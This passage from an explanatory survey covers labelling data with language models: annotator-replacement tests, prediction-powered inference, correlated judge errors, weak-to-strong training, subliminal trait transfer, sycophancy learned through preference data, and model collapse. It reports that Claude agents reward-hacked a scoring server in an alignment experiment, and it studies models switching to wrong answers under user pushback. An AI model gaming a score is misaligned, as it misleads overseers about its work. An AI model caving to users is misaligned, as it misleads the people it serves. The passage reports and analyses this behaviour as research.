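The test is least informative for choices between model outputs, the kind of label that assistants learn from. In most of the datasets of such choices, which covered outputs such as generated images or speech, human agreement was below 0.2. The margin grows as people disagree more, and in the simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Below that level, a model may be able to replace the annotators because their labels contain so little information.

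A model can also pass for the whole panel but fail for some groups within it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the program drew labels from all annotators. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test separately for 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, while the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Like any test that relies on human labels, the test cannot detect an error that the model and the annotators share.

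### Correcting a model's average with a few human labels

Often a researcher needs a total and has no use for the individual labels, for example when estimating what share of 100,000 posts contain misinformation. In that case, even a biased model can help. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that combines labels from a model on many items with human labels on a few:

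estimate = model's average over all items + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

Suppose the model marks 30% of the 100,000 posts as misinformation. People then label 1,000 posts chosen at random from the full set. Of those 1,000, the model marked 31% as misinformation and people marked 26%, so the model overstates the share by 5 points. The corrected estimate for the full set is 30 − 5 = 25%.

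The uncertainty depends on how often the model and the people disagree. Say that the model alone marks 7% of the sample as misinformation, and people alone mark another 2%. The difference between the two labels is then 0 for 91% of the posts, and its variance is 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.0875 / 1,000) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

With the human labels alone, the variance would be 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.192, and the margin would be 2.7 points. To reach a margin of 1.8 points without the model, people would have to label about 2,200 posts instead of 1,000.

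The method works whatever kind of mistakes the model makes, because the sample measures their net effect directly. A bad model only makes the estimate less precise. If the model had tossed a coin for each post, the estimate would still be right on average, but its margin would be about 4.1 points, worse than ignoring the model. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight λ (lambda), which sets how far the estimate relies on the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes this version out:

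estimate = λ × model's average + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the sample

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and is the same as the original method when λ is 1. The best value in this example is about 0.75, which gives an estimate of 25.25% with a margin of 1.7 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such a study: the number of human labels needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in human labels that the model's labels explain. Here R² is about 0.62, so 1,000 human labels combined with the model's labels give about the same precision as roughly 2,600 human labels alone.

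Other corrections use the same kind of sample differently. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates how often a model judge is right on true positives and on true negatives, then uses both estimates to correct the judge's raw rate. In the example, this gives 24.8%. The method needs many more human labels when the judge's accuracy is close to chance. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with a method called DSL in studies that use labels to estimate how one variable relates to another. On average, both came closer to the reference result than a small set of expert labels alone. DSL did better overall, but its results varied more between datasets.

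People can also label a sample that includes more of the items whose human labels are hard to predict, instead of a plain random sample. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, do this by giving each item its own chance of human review. An item with a one-in-four chance of review counts four times if a person labels it, so the selection doesn't bias the average. The researcher can check the result after every label and stop once it is precise enough. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

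All of this depends on how researchers choose the sample of posts for people to label. If they choose whichever posts are easiest to find, the model's errors on those posts may differ from its errors elsewhere. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the model's labels must be independent of the sample. A team that adjusts its prompt until the model does well on the 1,000 posts, and then uses the same posts for the correction, will underestimate how wrong the model is on the other 99,000.

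The method also does not change any individual label. In the example, the model disagrees with people on 9% of posts, so about 9,000 of its 100,000 labels remain wrong by human standards. The estimate of 25% is sound, but nobody knows which posts to relabel, and a student model trained on these labels would learn from the mistakes. As with a spot check, an estimate that is sound for the whole dataset may be wrong for part of it, so a researcher who wants an estimate for each country needs a human-labeled sample from each.

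### How much human labelling can a judge save?

A common use of these corrections is to measure a new model's accuracy with an existing model as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

To see why, suppose a judge marks a new model's answers as right or wrong. The model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 950 of the judge's verdicts are also correct. A judge could get that score by calling every answer correct, but its verdicts would then contain no information. At best, a judge that makes 50 mistakes would catch all 50 wrong answers but also reject 50 right ones, so half of its rejections would be mistakes. Its verdicts would explain about 47% of the variation in correctness,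 so by the rule of thumb they would save about 47% of the human labels.

The ceiling does not apply when the judge is clearly better than the model it is judging, as when a new model grades an old one. It also does not apply to the 100,000 posts. The model was right on 91% of the sample, while answering "no misinformation" every time would have been right on only 74%, which is why the model could save more than half of the labels there. But developers most want to save labels when evaluating their newest models, for which a better judge may not exist. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were even smaller than the ceiling allows.

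### Can a second model check the first?

If a model can't be its own standard, a project might use a different model as the standard, or the majority vote of several. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, and their complete agreement makes the labels look more reliable than they are.

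Real models' errors partly overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

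Comparing models' shared errors with random picking is a weak test, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. A mistake in the answer key would also make two models appear to share an error. But neither tempting options nor a faulty key explains why models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more on their errors than other pairs did. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not make better independent checks.

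Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also underrated stronger models, because it gave no credit for right answers that it had missed. A judge's bias depends on which model it is judging, so a correction for one model can't simply be reused for another. Kim and colleagues recommend a separate comparison with known answers for each pair of judge and model.

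### When the people are using models too

Every method so far assumes that people, rather than models, made the human labels. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether this assumption still held on Mechanical Turk. They repeated an older task in which workers summarised abstracts, recorded keystrokes to see who pasted text instead of typing it, and trained a classifier to recognise summaries written by a model. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model.

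Chatbots make summarising much easier, and Veselovsky and colleagues say the figure may not carry over to other tasks. Someone who only has to click "spam" or "not spam" saves little time by asking a chatbot. But the estimate dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release, and models are now far better and easier to access. Hiring more qualified people doesn't remove the problem, since the retail specialist who had chatbots rework her questions was an expert.

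When annotators secretly use models, a model tested against their labels looks more human than it is. Suppose the model being tested produced 40% of the labels from a panel of three annotators. When the Alternative Annotator Test leaves one person out, at least one of the other two labels will come from the model on 64% of the items, so on those items the test will partly compare the model with itself.

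It also spoils the correction of averages in a way that is hard to notice. In the example with 100,000 posts, people marked 26% of the sample as misinformation and the model marked 31%. If 40% of the supposedly human labels had come from the model, the human figure would have been about 28%. The correction would shrink from 5 points to 3, and the estimate would be 27% instead of 25%. The margin of error would also shrink, from 1.8 points to 1.4, because the two sets of labels would disagree less often. The researcher would report a range of 25.6% to 28.4%, which looks more precise but excludes the right answer.

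## What does a model inherit from labels made by another model?

Labels made by a teacher model contain its mistakes, but a student model trained on them may not repeat them all. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron became better than Mixtral, the model that generated its first training data. A student can also inherit habits that nobody could find by reading the labels. How much it inherits depends on the pattern of the teacher's mistakes, what the student has already learned and, for some traits, how closely the two models are related.

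### Training on one's own labels

In self-training, a model labels data for its own successor. Researchers first train a model on a small set of items labeled by people, then use it to produce labels, called pseudo-labels, for a much larger set. They keep the pseudo-labels in which the model's confidence exceeds some threshold and train a new model on these and the human-labeled items.

A model trained on another model's labels can learn patterns that the first model didn't. Suppose a spam filter has learned from a few hundred messages that "prize" suggests spam. It labels 100,000 new messages and marks those containing "prize" as spam with high confidence. Many of them also contain "voucher", a word that did not occur in the original set. A second filter trained on these labels gives "voucher" a high weight and catches messages that mention a voucher but no prize. It learns this from how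 words occur together in the unlabelled mail. Mistakes spread in the same way. If a school's newsletters advertise a raffle with prizes, the second filter may learn to block anything with the school's name in it.

In some pseudo-labelling methods, the model labels new data while it is still training. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, point out that such a model is inaccurate and has low confidence at first. They got better results on ImageNet by using a separate teacher model that had finished training. They took about 300 million pictures from an internal Google collection and ignored the existing labels. A small network discarded every picture for which its confidence was 0.3 or less. The team then balanced the categories by dropping some pictures and duplicating others, which left 130 million pictures, 81 million of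 them distinct.

Xie and colleagues trained a teacher model on ImageNet's human labels and used it to label a separate set of pictures. A larger student model learned from both sets, then became the teacher for the next round. After three rounds, accuracy on ImageNet was 88.4%, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier network of the same type. They attribute 0.5 points of the gain to the larger network and 2.9 to the method. The method added about 0.8 points when they ran only one round with a student no larger than its teacher.

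The noise in Noisy Student training makes the student's task harder than the teacher's. The teacher labels a clean picture, but the student has to give the same label to a distorted copy while random parts of its network are switched off. It therefore learns to recognize dogs in shifted pictures, even if the teacher would have missed some of them. On ImageNet-A, a set of especially difficult photographs, the largest network scored 49.6% without this training and 83.7% with it. This is stronger evidence that the training helps than the 2.9-point gain on ImageNet, whose test labels contain many errors.

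### Two teachers with the same error rate

A teacher model's accuracy is a poor predictor of what its student will learn. Suppose two teachers each mislabel 20% of the mail. Teacher A makes its mistakes at random. Invoices make up 20% of the mail, and Teacher B marks all of them as spam but labels everything else correctly.

About 80% of A's labels are right for every kind of message. Nothing about a message shows whether A got it wrong, so the student does best by predicting the more common label for that kind. With only five messages of a kind, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones about 6% of the time. With 25, this happens less than once in 2,000 cases, so with enough data the student learns the correct rule.

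Model B consistently mislabels invoices as spam, so a student model trained on its labels learns to make the same mistake. Training on more of B's labels only increases the student's confidence that invoices are spam.

| | Student of teacher A | Student of teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with its teacher's labels | 80% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 80% |

A project that tested the students on their teachers' labels would pick the wrong one.

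*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compares training on a teacher model's labels with training on randomly corrupted labels, using a set of science questions. In the first case, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's answers perfectly. It learned the teacher's errors and hardly improved on it. In the second, the team flipped some of the true labels at random until the set was as inaccurate as the teacher. The student became much more accurate than these labels.

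Errors don't have to be perfectly random for this to work. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), networks learned to read handwritten digits from data with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. They did about as well when the wrong labels tended to be digits easily confused with the right one, until the most common wrong label appeared nearly as often as the right one. Teacher B is past that limit for invoices, because its most common label for them is wrong. Errors in real labels often partly follow a pattern, as B's do. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a statistical test confirming that the label errors in a large set of clothing photographs depended on the picture. It also warns that some methods for coping with wrong labels do considerably worse with such errors than with random ones.

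### Can a weak teacher train a strong student?

Burns and colleagues were mainly interested in a future problem. If models become more capable than people, human labels will come from the weaker party. The team imitated this situation with two models, a small one as the teacher and a large one as the student. They trained the teacher on correct labels and had it label new items, then trained the student on those labels. For comparison, they trained a copy of the large model on correct labels. The main measure was

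share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, its student scores 75% and the large model trained on correct labels scores 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

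| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT's answers | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

In nearly every case, the student models outperformed the models that labeled their training data. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned much of what it needs from ordinary text, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. GPT-3 had similarly learned to follow instructions by training on answers that were often wrong.

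The students copied some of their teachers' errors, and many got worse if they trained for too long. Larger students copied fewer errors. To discourage copying, the team added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when the label disagrees. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of the methods they tried, including this one, helped in every setting.

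In another test, the team wrote the teacher's answer into each question, as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" This made the answer trivial to copy, and the average share recovered fell from about 20% to almost zero. The result is worrying because a future model that learns from human labels may have read enough human writing to predict human mistakes very well. The students also had the advantage of training on text by people who could do these tasks, whereas little existing text shows how to do something no person can.

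The weakest result is also the most relevant to current assistants, because it concerns the preference labels they learn from.

### Which of the teacher's errors get through?

Later work supports the idea that a student surpasses its teacher when it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) traces a formal version of this idea to Lang and colleagues. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several possible reasons why a student can't reproduce the mistakes. The student may have more capacity than the teacher, its training may restrict it more heavily, or training may stop before it has absorbed the errors.

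Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out exactly for a simple class of students:

student's error = error it would have with perfect labels + the part of the teacher's error it can represent

In one of their examples, two teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one and 6 with the other. One way to get these figures is to split each teacher's error into parts of 4 and 1, and to assume that the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3, lower than the teacher's, if it can represent only the small part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it can represent only the large part.

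Choosing the most accurate teacher can therefore be a bad mistake. Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can reliably reveal which teacher is better for a given student, but that a limited number of correct labels can. The proofs cover linear students, such as a simple classifier on top of a fixed network, so they can at most suggest how large language models behave.

Experiments with language models suggest something similar. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that the gains from training a strong model on a weaker model's labels depend heavily on the two models knowing different things. Since more capable models also share more of their mistakes, they may gain less from training on one another's labels.

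In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported nearly complete success on one version of the problem. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models on a chat dataset. A team of Claude agents then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%.

The agents could send their predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. According to Anthropic, this encouraged reward hacking, and practical limits on submissions didn't prevent it. Every score also reveals something about the correct labels, and nobody would have those labels if the student really were beyond human judgement. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says in its headline that the results "vanished in production". The 97% is better evidence of what agents can achieve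 with a reliable score to aim at than of what weak labels can do alone.

### A preference passed on in numbers

So far, the student has inherited mistakes in the labels themselves. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can also inherit a trait from labels that have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

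1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student trains on the remaining lists, without seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes says "cat" much more often than before. Each list is a good answer to its prompt, so an auditor would have no reason to reject it.

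One explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same internal structure can match the change by adjusting itself in the same way, and this adjustment also makes it fond of cats. Cloud's team gave a mathematical argument for this when both models start from the same weights, and found no transfer between models that started from different weights. A shared base model therefore seemed necessary, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is.

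Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the requirement in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They also trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the animal than any control student was, and by how much they typically exceeded their own control.

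| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary, since Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models of different sizes and designs. Many of their strongest results between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so those results may overstate how much transfer would occur in practice.

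The advantage of a shared base model largely disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. The training text still never mentioned the animal, but the probabilities could include one for its name. Removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer but did not always eliminate it. Developers increasingly train models this way, so this result may matter more in practice than the one with lists of numbers.

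Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training, but only 12.9% of the time without it. The rate before training was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they trained a whole model, though their model was far smaller. The effect evidently depends on the model and the training settings, so it is an unreliable way to pass on a trait deliberately and is also difficult to rule out.

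The trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can become more likely to give an answer related to the teacher's trait, so a test for the exact trait can miss part of what the student inherited.

### How Olmo 3 learned to give in

Something similar to the laboratory result with number lists has happened in a real assistant's training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. They chose 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to each answer with one of 11 replies, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." They counted a switch to a wrong answer as sycophantic agreement.

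Olmo did this 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards, and the last stage of training left the rate about the same. The preference data had two main parts of 125,000 pairs each. In one, a GPT model picked the better answer. The other used delta learning, in which the larger model's answer is automatically labeled as better. Training on the delta learning pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone raised it less than half as much as the full dataset did.

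Olmo hadn't learned to give in to users from examples of that behavior. Only 4% of the data consisted of longer conversations, and a search found 11 examples of a user correcting a fact. The preferred answers agreed with the user no more often than the rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues explain the result with the formula for DPO, the method behind Olmo's preference training. If one model wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is

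ln(probability that the preferred model writes the answer / probability that the rejected model writes it)

Such a reward favours anything more typical of the preferred model, including behaviour that never appears in the data. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, gave in to the user 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Similarly, Geng's toy model had been trained on pairs that differed by a single heading and had learned to fill its answers with headings.

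Several controls support this explanation. When the team swapped the labels so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, Olmo's rate fell to 0.6%. Training Olmo only to imitate the preferred answers raised its rate less than half as much as the original method did, while six other methods that learn from pairs raised it at least as much. The team then trained 15 new versions of Olmo on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the rates of the two models in each pair accounted for 76% of the variation in the new versions' rates.

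The swapped labels are the most persuasive control because the prompts and answers stayed the same. The study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. But the explanation isn't specific to sycophancy, so any habit that differs between the two models could spread this way, and a developer would have to think of the habit to test for it.

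### Judges that favour their own students

If a student model inherits its teacher's habits, a judge model related to the teacher may score the student's answers higher because of those habits alone. *Great Models Think Alike* reports that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, extending earlier findings that judges favor their own answers.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) examines cases where a student was trained on data from a model related to its judge. Each judge was clearly biased towards its own student. The bias was larger for small students and for certain types of question, and it was especially hard to detect on subjective questions, which have no answer key to check the judgments against.

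A student model may get a high score from a related judge because the judge is biased or because the student is good. A second judge helps to tell which. Suppose student A learned from model A, and student B from model B. Model A prefers student A's answers in 65% of comparisons, while model B prefers them in only 45% of the same comparisons. The quality of the answers can't explain this 20-point difference, because both models judged the same answers. If each judge favours its own student equally, a neutral judge would prefer student A's answers in 55% of comparisons, a lead of 10 points over student B. With model A as the only judge, that lead would look three times as large.

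The same problem can arise in training. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers that Olmo 3 Think learned from, and later scored Olmo's answers to chat prompts. If Qwen gives higher scores to text in its own style, it would reward Olmo for having copied that style.

### What happens when models keep training on model output?

A student model can become the next teacher, as in Noisy Student, and text from today's models can end up in the training data of later ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned in 2024 that models deteriorate if this continues. Researchers call this deterioration model collapse, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

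An example with one variable shows how the information disappears. Suppose the answers people write to a question are 100 words long on average, with a variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of 10 words. A very simple model looks at 20 answers, calculates the mean and variance of their lengths, and generates 20 new lengths from a bell curve with those values. The next model sees only the new lengths, and so on. On average,

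variance after t rounds = 100 × (1 − 1/20)^t

The variance in answer length shrinks because each model measures the spread around the mean of its own sample, and 20 values always lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. After 20 rounds, the expected variance is 36, and the mean has typically drifted about 8 words from the true value.

With 20,000 examples per round instead of twenty, the same loss of variance would take about 20,000 rounds. But rare answers can disappear much sooner. An answer that people give once in 20,000 times has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample, and a model never trained on it may never produce it.

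Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this assumes each generation throws away the earlier data. They found that collapse doesn't occur if the real data stays in the training set and synthetic data accumulates beside it. Keeping the earlier data also prevents collapse in the example. If each model fits all the lengths so far, including the original 20, every new round makes up a smaller share of the data. The expected variance then never falls below about 92, and the mean is typically less than 3 words off.

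*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) accepts this result but points out that synthetic data can come to dominate the growing collection, so the final model may still be worse than one trained on the real data alone. It also describes a scheme in which each round combines the real data with output from only the latest model, which avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* cites evidence that adding new real data in each round also avoids collapse.

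Much of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. Keeping the original data stops the errors from growing without limit, but doesn't make synthetic data as good as real data. These results also don't directly describe projects that select their synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left filtering by people for future work, and a verifier that rejects wrong answers adds information that the previous model's output lacked. Noisy Student also kept ImageNet's human labels in every round and used real pictures, so only the model-made labels could drift.

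### Which safeguards work?

The traditional safeguard is to discard labels in which the teacher has little confidence, but this has limited value. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels with the highest confidence. This helped when about 60% of the teacher's labels were correct, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%, probably because having more data then helped more than filtering. A confidence threshold also doesn't remove the teacher's confident mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites research in which such labels made training fail when the new data differed from the old.

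Stopping training early has better support. Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best point raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 on preferences. They needed correct labels to find that point, and using the teacher's labels instead worked less well. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, and adds that the teacher's confidence should match its accuracy. Even a few correct labels are therefore useful for choosing the teacher and the stopping point.

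Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspicious preference pairs from Olmo's training data, with little effect on its sycophancy. In earlier research, the same method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by filtering out 30,000 examples. Each of Olmo's pairs apparently carried a tiny part of the signal, and about 75,000 delta learning pairs were enough to produce the sycophancy in full.

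Changing the source of the answers did affect sycophancy. Tülu 3's original preference data contained answers from many models, judged by GPT-4o, and training on it slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. They recommend taking preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, and suggest that a practical way to do this is to have a judge choose among answers from a large pool of models. Using a judge costs more than using the size rule, and the judge may favour answers from models related to it.
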